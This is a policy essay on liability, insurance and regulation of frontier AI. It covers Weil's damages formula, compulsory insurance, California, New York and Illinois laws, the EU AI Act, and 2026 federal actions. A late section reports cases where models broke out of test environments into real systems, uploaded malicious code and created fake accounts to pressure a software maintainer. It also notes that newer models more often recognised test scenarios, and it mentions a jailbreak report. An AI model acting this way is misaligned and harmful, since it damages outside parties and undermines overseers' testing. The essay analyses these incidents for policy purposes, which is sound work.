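Weil suggests that experts could estimate the larger risk by testing the system. For each route to catastrophe, they would use one set of tests to estimate the chance that the system could follow it, and another to estimate the chance that it would if it could. The jury would then decide what a reasonable developer should have believed at the time of release. The experts can use the accident to identify which routes to examine, but they must not raise their estimates merely because it happened. Juries already put figures on pain and suffering after hearing rival experts, and Weil thinks rough estimates are good enough if they are right on average.

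Even if jury awards are correct on average, a company will pay too little on average if it can't afford the highest ones. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, but half of juries would award $2 billion and half $18 billion. A company with $20 billion would pay $10 billion on average. A company with $10 billion would pay only $6 billion on average, because it couldn't pay the larger award in full.

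The total may depend mostly on the least certain part of the estimate. In the interview, Weil's hypothetical system also has a one in a million chance of causing human extinction. With eight billion people alive, that means 8,000 more expected deaths, which adds $80 billion to the original $1 billion. A jury that put the chance at one in 100 million would add only $0.8 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody can justify such figures applies to juries as much as to regulators.

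Weil replies that any policy depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. He adds that a regulator has to make it before the system has failed, and must also work out which precautions are worth requiring. He is right about the timing, but a regulator can use a break-even calculation to justify a cheap testing requirement without a precise estimate. A jury, by contrast, has to name a sum, and the developer's incentives depend on it.

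Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, adds that liability needs no prior agreement about how dangerous AI is. Legislators who disagree about the danger may pass a useless rule, an excessive one or none, while a court can wait until someone is hurt and then decide who should pay. This is a strong argument for ordinary injuries, because the court can base what the company owes on the harm that occurred. But when the award is for a disaster that did not happen, the court still has to settle the same disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

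Developers also have to act before any jury has decided. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung warn in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that the companies most eager to release powerful systems may be those that wrongly believe their own are safe. Weil would address this by making insurance compulsory, so that a developer could go ahead only if a cautious insurer agreed.

### Preventing the lawsuit instead of the disaster

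A developer might train its system never to deceive patients in clinical trials without making it any more honest elsewhere. Weil's formula is meant to make this pointless. If the number of expected cases falls from ten to five while the larger risk stays at $1 billion, the extra damages per case rise from $100 million to $200 million. The developer pays less ordinary compensation but still expects to pay $1 billion for the larger risk.

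The formula works this way only if courts divide the risk by the number of cases the developer could expect at release. Weil also suggests using the harm the system has actually done, which is easier to measure. But then a developer with a 10% chance of a single lawsuit would pay $1 billion a tenth of the time, or $100 million on average. Weil acknowledges that with either method, a developer that prevented every smaller accident would pay nothing, however dangerous its system remained.

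A company can also avoid learning about the danger. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that liability discourages developers from investigating risks, because their findings may help claimants prove causation or recklessness. This problem is worse for AI than for most products, since developers employ most of the people who could discover the risks. Weil's scheme might add to it, because the tests he wants juries to rely on would determine how much the developer owed.

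Liability can even favour publishing a model's weights, the more dangerous way to release it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may have logs showing that a criminal used it for a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights instead, the victims may never be able to prove which model the criminal used. Ramakrishnan also worries that a company already facing a ruinous claim has little left to lose, so it may rush into riskier work in the hope of earning enough to survive.

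He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that failed to look for dangers or hire independent evaluators, and make their directors personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts this would be enough. Someone with the power to inspect developers would still have to check, before any harm occurred, that they were investigating dangers properly.

### Strict liability or negligence?

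Weil prefers strict liability partly because he expects courts to examine too few of a developer's decisions in negligence cases. If the driver of a large SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Similarly, he expects courts to ask only whether AI developers used established safety techniques, not whether they should have released the system at all.

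Ramakrishnan replies that courts already ask that question about other products. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. AI developers have argued that they took reasonable precautions, but he found no case in which one argued that nobody could have prevented its system's misbehaviour. He would let a jury infer negligence when a system does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, which would bring the two rules closer together.

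Like Shavell, he considers the judgment-proof problem milder under negligence. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% chance of disaster, but a disaster from the more profitable release would cause $5 trillion of damage instead of $1 trillion. Under strict liability alone, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury to clear the developer. Weil's punitive damages would also treat the two releases differently, since their expected losses are $50 billion and $10 billion. The objection is therefore weaker against Weil's full proposal, as long as a warning is likely and the developer could pay the larger award.

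Strict liability could also harm the people it is supposed to protect. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that broad strict liability would duplicate insurance people already have. The extra cost might exceed the value of any safety improvement.

### What insurers can add

Compulsory insurance would let a regulator avoid a yes-or-no decision on each system. Weil suggests that the regulator could estimate the worst harm a system might do and require that much cover. The developer could go ahead if it found an insurer willing to sell it a policy it could afford. But he puts the largest policies now available at around $10 billion, enough to pay for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. His paper treated harms of up to $1 trillion as insurable. In the interview he recommends starting with a low limit and raising it for companies that prove they can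 buy more.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) asks when insurance reduces harm and when it makes the insured company careless. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the answer. He argues that insurers can do the most good by preventing catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the insured company's customers, because customers already have some power to punish a company whose products hurt them. He expects the best results from specialised insurers, especially mutuals, which are owned by the companies they insure. Where many insurers compete, one that pays for safety research may lose customers to a cheaper rival that doesn't.

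Trout expects little benefit from requiring many companies to buy about $100 million of AI insurance, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would use their own insurance subsidiaries. He prefers requiring only a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes and barring them from using insurers owned by a single developer.

Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover for 6–10% of the insured amount, whereas cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5%. He expects nobody would offer a policy above about $500 million, so the government would have to either persuade developers to form a mutual or force insurers to share the risk.

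Even $2 billion of cover would pay for only 0.2% of the losses from a $1 trillion disaster, so the $1 billion precaution would lower a fair premium for the company in the table by only $10 million. For dangers of that size, insurers would have to reduce harm mainly by inspecting developers and refusing to cover those that neglected safety.

Nuclear insurance shows how this might work. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor operators to carry a set amount of insurance and caps their liability. Operators must also contribute to one another's losses after a large accident. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the required cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more where it finds problems. Trout takes this as evidence in favour of having a single specialised insurer. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects the same plants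 and can close them, so we can't tell from the safety record how much the insurer improved safety.

Weil thinks the Price-Anderson Act is a poor model for AI because its cap on liability leaves the public to bear the worst losses. He considers that tolerable for reactors, which regulators know how to make safe, but not for AI systems, which nobody yet knows how to make reliably safe. A cap also removes the incentive to prevent harms above it, which are the harms his scheme is meant to reach.

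Trout also reviews how insurers have priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. He concludes that they cope fairly well with dangers they have recognised, even when the probabilities are uncertain, but fail badly with those they have not considered. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums that year. Their losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, largely because criminals exploited the shift to remote work during the pandemic. Life insurers, which had long planned for pandemics, coped fairly well. Terrorism fits the same pattern, in that American insurers generally covered it at no extra charge before September 2001. Many excluded it after the attacks, and in 2002 Congress agreed that the government would share future losses.

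People have already named many possible AI catastrophes, so insurers would not start from ignorance. But cyber insurers did well partly because they excluded or limited catastrophic losses, which an AI policy would have to cover. Their profits also show that they charged enough overall, but not that they could tell careful customers from careless ones. Trout accepts this but thinks even crude premiums, based on the size of a company's operations, would discourage developers from expanding too fast.

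Another proposal would make rival AI companies pay whatever the responsible company could not. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a version in which riskier companies would pay more, under a formula that might use computing power and revenue. Sharing liability would give developers a reason to watch one another. But ten companies with $20 billion each could contribute at most $200 billion, so a $1 trillion disaster would bankrupt all of them. A formula based on size would also give a large, careful developer little credit for its precautions.

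### What courts can do before regulators act

Weil's 2024 article was a reply to an article on the legal website Lawfare, in which van der Merwe and his co-authors gave tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary, role". If they had to choose between tort law and regulation, they would choose regulation. Judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider it unfair. Cases can take years, and most end in settlements, which create no precedent for other developers. Tort law also does little about harms such as election interference, which cause no injury or property damage that a victim could sue over.

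Van der Merwe and colleagues still want to keep tort law, both before and after any regulation takes effect. Courts can judge each case on its facts when the technology has changed faster than the rules, and companies may find many courts harder to influence than one agency. They also warn against promising immunity to every developer that follows a set of rules, because developers would then have less reason to do more than the rules require.

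Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic about existing law. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), they argue that courts don't need to understand what happened inside an AI system. Courts can ask whether the company behaved reasonably or whether a safer design was available, as they do for other products. Abraham and Sharkey want different rules for different uses, including negligence, product liability and strict liability. They discussed their work in November 2026 on a podcast titled *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do*. Their main examples, self-driving cars and chatbots, mostly involve harms that a company can pay for. Courts can start addressing those harms without a new statute or any agreement about catastrophic risks.

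Courts are already hearing such cases. Ramakrishnan lists complaints accusing OpenAI of causing suicides and killings through its chatbot, including several filed in late 2025. People killed by a chatbot user, or shown in deepfake images without their consent, may never have used the product, so they could not have protected themselves by choosing a safer one. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) reports on a lawsuit over deepfake images and on proposed federal legislation that would make developers liable for some of what their systems produce. These cases could produce large awards, but Weil's formula would add extra damages for catastrophe only if the same fault also made a catastrophe more likely.

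Many harms never reach a judge. In *Visible to the Court*, Pang (2026) studied American federal court opinions and found a gap between documented AI incidents and the harms people litigate. The study doesn't cover state courts, where many of the suits against OpenAI began, or settlements that left no opinion. But if many victims don't sue, Weil's scheme would have to award more to each successful claimant to work.

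A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design, SB 358, deals with a narrower problem. An AI agent asked to start a profitable internet business might secretly steal strangers' identities. The user would have done nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. The bill would make the developer liable if the agent's conduct would be a legal wrong had a person done it, and if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. This would help victims of ordinary fraud, but it would not give a developer the money to pay for a catastrophe.

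Ramakrishnan has moved towards regulation as AI has become more capable. In September 2024, a few months after the Lawfare article, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed rules might be premature and that the United States should build on tort law instead. In 2026 he argued that liability could no longer be the main response, because highly dangerous capabilities were emerging. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

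## How do current AI rules divide between acting before and after harm?

Several governments now require AI developers to look for dangers in their own systems, but hardly any can block a release until the developer shows the system is safe. Most of the rules apply before harm occurs and mainly require large developers to publish and follow a safety plan. The most drastic American action of 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models, came after the models were released and was not based on any AI statute.

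The table classifies the main regimes, along with two proposals that have not become law.

| Regime | Timing | Generality | Ambition | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Before release and during use | All developers, with extra duties for the most powerful models | Moderate | Developer must assess and reduce risks; Commission must justify stepping in |
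| EU duties for high-risk uses | Before sale, from December 2027 | All systems for listed uses | High | Company must show that its system conforms |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Mostly before or at release; incident reports afterwards | All large frontier developers | Low, except for Illinois's audits | State must prove a violation, but not harm |
| June federal framework | Before release | Models that an intelligence agency designates | Low, because it is voluntary | Nobody has to prove anything |
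| June export-control order | After release | One company | High | Company needed permission |
| September accord | Before harm | Six companies | Moderate, but voluntary | Companies must hire outside auditors |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Before harm | One model at a time | Low | Government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Before development | All developers | Very high | Nobody has to show that a particular system is dangerous |

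### Europe's duties for models and for uses

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates AI models separately from their uses. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to document it and give information to companies that build on it. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It is up to the developer to argue that a model is safer than its size suggests.

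Only the duty to report incidents depends on something going wrong. The other duties apply before any harm, but they do not amount to pre-market approval, because the developer can release a model without waiting for the Commission to agree.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The Next Web, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026), reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, the Commission can also have a model withdrawn or recalled. It can make a developer reduce a particular risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The developer therefore has to produce evidence first, and the Commission has to justify any intervention.

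The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The company must manage risks, check its data, arrange human oversight and show before sale that the system complies with the Act, though for most uses it may assess this itself. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards companies were meant to follow were not ready.

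### Three state laws built from one text

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) came first, and the other two states copied most of its definitions.

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European threshold. The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The laws target catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack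 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it decides whether a model is too dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model's weights. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models internally, because some dangers can arise before release.

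| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing required before developing or operating a model | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

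All three laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The duties other than incident reporting apply whether or not anything has gone wrong, and the state doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt to sue a developer that breaks them. But the developer may publish its risk summary on the day it releases the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object.

New York has a registration requirement of the kind Carpenter recommends as a first step. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement has to contain only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details, not evidence that the model is safe. Illinois has a similar requirement and fines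 developers $1,000 a day for ignoring it.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company the main duties cover. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $300 million.

### New safety measures or existing practice?

The state AI laws largely codify what companies already do, as did most of the later car-safety standards that Mashaw and Harfst studied. The California Legislature wrote into SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry practice, and New York's act contains almost the same sentence. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* also says that much of California's law codifies what major companies already claim to do.

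Some stricter provisions proposed in California did not become law. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* reports that SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required extensive testing before release and a way to shut models down. SB 53 requires neither. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not include them.

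New York also narrowed its law. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the earlier version barred developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. That would have limited what developers could release as well as what they had to publish. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the present amounts, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments in March 2026 brought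 the act into line with California's law.

This fits Mashaw and Harfst's finding that general safety standards are hard to adopt in the United States, but court review can't be the whole explanation. One governor vetoed a bill, another negotiated changes, and California's legislators dropped the audits themselves. No court struck these provisions down. Fear of litigation may have played some part, but companies and governors can weaken an ambitious rule without that fear. Europe has also postponed duties, which suggests that the difficulty isn't purely American.

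Turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty still has some effect. A developer now risks a fine if it ignores its own framework when a rival is about to release something better, and it may not mislead the public about whether it is complying. Employees who work on these risks are protected if they report a serious danger. The weakness is that the developer writes the framework and may rewrite it. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification.

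Illinois went furthest, because the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the governor signed the act in July 2026 and that the other two states have no equivalent requirement. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted documents, and must report on the company's internal controls. The developer must then publish a redacted version of the report.

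The compulsory audit comes closest of any provision in the three laws to being technology-forcing. But the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough, so a company that set itself low standards and met them could pass.

### A voluntary federal framework and a compulsory letter

The federal government moved between the two approaches for most of June 2026. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that President Trump delayed an order on advanced AI because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, then signed a weaker one a few weeks later.

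The order the president signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section covering these steps authorises a compulsory licence or permit. Just Security, a website on national-security law, points out that the president could not have created one anyway without relying on an existing statute or asking Congress for a new one.

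Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law, which was written for another purpose, to order Anthropic to get approval before letting foreign nationals use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the order came without warning in a secret letter, and that it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreign national types a question and gets an answer. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export-control law unprecedented.

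The order worked much like a recall. The models were already on the market, and the government acted against one company over an apparent defect, without writing a general standard. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the trigger seems to have been a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. But in a car recall the agency has to prove the defect. Here the government published no test results and had set no threshold for what made a model too dangerous.

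Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Outsiders can't tell whether those 19 days prevented any harm, because they don't know what the danger was or what changed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reported that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small number of American companies at the government's request. It concluded that the voluntary programme had been a licensing system from the start.

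Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the result licensing that is voluntary in name only. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the letter imposed the pre-approval that the June order had ruled out, but with less process. Both objections concern the lack of rules more than the decision to act. Under a licensing statute, Anthropic would at least have known beforehand what it had to show and how to appeal.

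The episode fits the other half of Mashaw and Harfst's theory. An order against one company needed only a letter, while a general licensing rule would have needed Congress. The order was also easy to reverse, but the same lack of procedure made it hard for anyone to plan. In May 2025 the department had announced that it would rescind an earlier AI export rule because the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to another Just Security article. Axios warns that foreign customers may conclude they shouldn't depend on American AI.

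The voluntary framework has remained secret. Conner noted in October that the public still didn't know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether developers could share their models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November 2026 that officials would not release the details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Keeping a rule secret can protect information that would help attackers, but it also prevents other developers from learning what they should do.

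### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. In *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter calls them the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may be in place before the standards are.

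If the companies keep to these dates, they will have had auditors for a year by the time Illinois requires them. The Illinois requirement would then also partly codify existing practice, but it would still bind a company that left the accord or never joined it. The two kinds of audit may differ in what they examine.

An agreement among six companies can be faster to adopt than a statute and easier to revise. It is weakest when a company stands to gain a great deal by breaking it. Nobody can sue a company for ignoring a purely voluntary commitment, though the government could punish the company in other ways, as the June letter showed.

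### Two bills with opposite burdens

Anthropic has proposed federal legislation. Politico published the company's confidential draft on 16 October, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes it. Under the draft, organisations that evaluate models would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

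A court hearing would protect developers from another letter like the one in June. But the word "imminent" is a difficulty, because a judge might well decide that a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster is not imminent, however large the expected loss. The government would also need its evidence early. If a developer was about to publish a model's weights, a ruling a week later would come too late.

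Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Nobody would have to estimate the chance that a particular banned system would cause a catastrophe, because Congress would already have decided that systems of that kind were not worth the risk.

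The proposed superintelligence ban would solve the problem of proof, but if the danger turned out to be small, the ban would do far more damage than an unnecessary testing requirement. How the ban defines the traits it covers also determines how soon it takes effect. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that existing systems would already be illegal. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

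Pre-market approval lies between these two bills in strictness. It would require the developer to show that a particular model was safe enough. Anthropic's draft instead requires the government to show that the model is dangerous, while the ban prohibits the developer from building it at all.

### AI models that broke into real systems

In the summer of 2026, several companies discovered that their models had attacked real computer systems during tests. These incidents show how well governments respond when something has gone wrong but the damage is still limited.

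Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide their actions.

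Other companies had similar cases. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August) describes one at Meta, and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September) reports that Google confirmed one. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents left a test environment and hacked other systems.

A government test also went wrong. In July the UK AI Security Institute ran Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks. Newer Claude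 models attacked less often, but their outputs also more often described the scenario as a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

On a plain reading, none of the three state laws would have required a report of these break-ins. A "critical safety incident" generally involves death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The one exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases, and in the British one the model deceived an outsider, not its developer. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would therefore not have applied.

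This is a serious gap in laws about catastrophic risk, because near misses are the most useful incidents to report. They reveal a danger while there is still time to act on it. Legislators could easily fix the gap by requiring developers to report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they are complying with the AI Act, already includes a similar promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days.

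Regulators moved more slowly than the companies. The Commission got its enforcement powers three days after Anthropic's first disclosure. By mid-October, about eleven weeks later, it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contained and tested their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, according to a Reuters summary.

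Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But the exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions, so the Commission may have to decide whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world one when someone connects it to the internet by mistake.

American law offers no obvious alternative. The June order directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but the main hacking statute punishes intentional access, and a company that misconfigured a test probably did not intend the access. The systems' owners could sue for damages if they noticed the attack and could show a loss.

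A response after the event may be good enough for harm on this scale. The companies disclosed what had happened, outside researchers learned from it, and the four-month delay before a formal investigation did little harm as far as anyone knows. The same delay would be far too long if a model copied itself onto other computers or helped someone release a pathogen. The disclosures also depended on the companies noticing the break-ins and choosing to report them publicly.

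### Rules that can be corrected

Since nobody knows how dangerous the next models will be, legislators have tried to write early rules they can adjust. They use thresholds to limit who has to comply, incident reports to learn what is going wrong, and broad principles to be made specific later.

A developer knows before training whether a model will cross a threshold based on computing power, but such a threshold becomes a poorer guide to danger as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition would burden fairly harmless models. California's legislators worried that a definition could be too narrow, and wrote that models behind the frontier might one day also pose a catastrophic risk.

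The June order uses capability instead. Testing whether a model can find and exploit software flaws comes much closer to measuring what worries the government. But the test can't happen until the developer has built the model, and a classified test is hard for outsiders to check. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so it might miss a model that was ordinary at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens. A reasonable compromise would use computing power to decide who must run tests, and the results to decide who needs stricter safeguards.

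Correcting a threshold in time requires someone with the power to change it. The European Commission can amend the EU's computing threshold, subject to objections from the European Parliament and member governments. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's legislators gave their financial regulator broad power to make rules, which should help it fill gaps without another bill, though those rules are open to the usual court challenges.

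Incident reports are meant to supply evidence, but the current systems will produce it slowly. California's first public summary is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The summaries will omit company names, and the reports themselves are exempt from public-records laws. Secrecy may make companies more candid, but it also keeps developers from learning from one another's mistakes unless officials pass the information on. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

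Europe relied most on principles that would become specific later. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code of practice sets out how. Independent experts drafted the code in less than a year, with comments from companies and others, and they can revise it without reopening the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the law, which suggests that Meta expected it to require something new.

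The high-risk duties were postponed largely because the technical standards were late, which shows how this design can fail. A principle without details gives companies little guidance and makes violations hard for a regulator to prove. Governor Hochul made a similar complaint about New York's first version. Legislators who choose this design need a default that applies when the details are late. Otherwise, a company that dislikes the duty benefits from every delay in writing the standard.

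None of these designs limits how fast a developer may move to more powerful systems, as an adaptive speed limit would. They let governments learn more, but most of the laws don't say what has to happen if governments learn of a problem. Under SB 53, for example, a California developer that reports a critical incident doesn't have to stop using the model unless its own framework requires it.

### Light rules and strong ones

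Londono (2026) argues for restraint in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The piece comments on a framework proposed by Senator Maria Cantwell. Londono accepts that a federal law on frontier AI could help consumers and companies, but only if it replaces state laws. Londono says experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

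That argument is stronger against future state laws than against the three that exist. The existing laws share the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions, so a developer that meets the strictest version of each duty will mostly satisfy all three. They also let companies follow an equivalent federal reporting standard, if one appears. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which also considers bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. A patchwork would become more burdensome if states began to require different tests or safeguards.

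Londono's argument also leaves open how strict the single federal law should be. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes a bipartisan June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would make the state regime national. It also describes a December 2025 executive order that threatened to withhold federal funds from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. Several states narrowed their laws, but California, New York and Illinois kept theirs. If Congress overrode state laws without adopting an equivalent, it would remove most of the compulsory safety duties that now apply to American developers.

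*Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell 2026) argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as regulating frontier models, and that developers can't be expected to manage that risk alone. A hospital, for example, knows far more than a developer about how a model's wrong answer could hurt its patients. But the incidents of 2026 happened while developers and a government institute were testing models, so no rule for hospitals or banks would have prevented them.

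In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, published on Just Security, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues for stronger government action, saying that the June order contained the basic structure of a workable system but did not make it compulsory. The government would test models, get access before release and help choose who received them first. But a developer that expected bad results could decline to take part, even though its model would be the one that most needed testing.

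The export-control letter strengthens this argument because it shows that the government will use compulsion even without a statute designed for AI. A law requiring access before release would let officials find a problem, like the one Amazon apparently reported, before customers came to rely on the model. It would also have to specify who decides, on what evidence, how quickly, and how the developer can appeal. Much of that detail is still missing at the state level too. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, notes that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.
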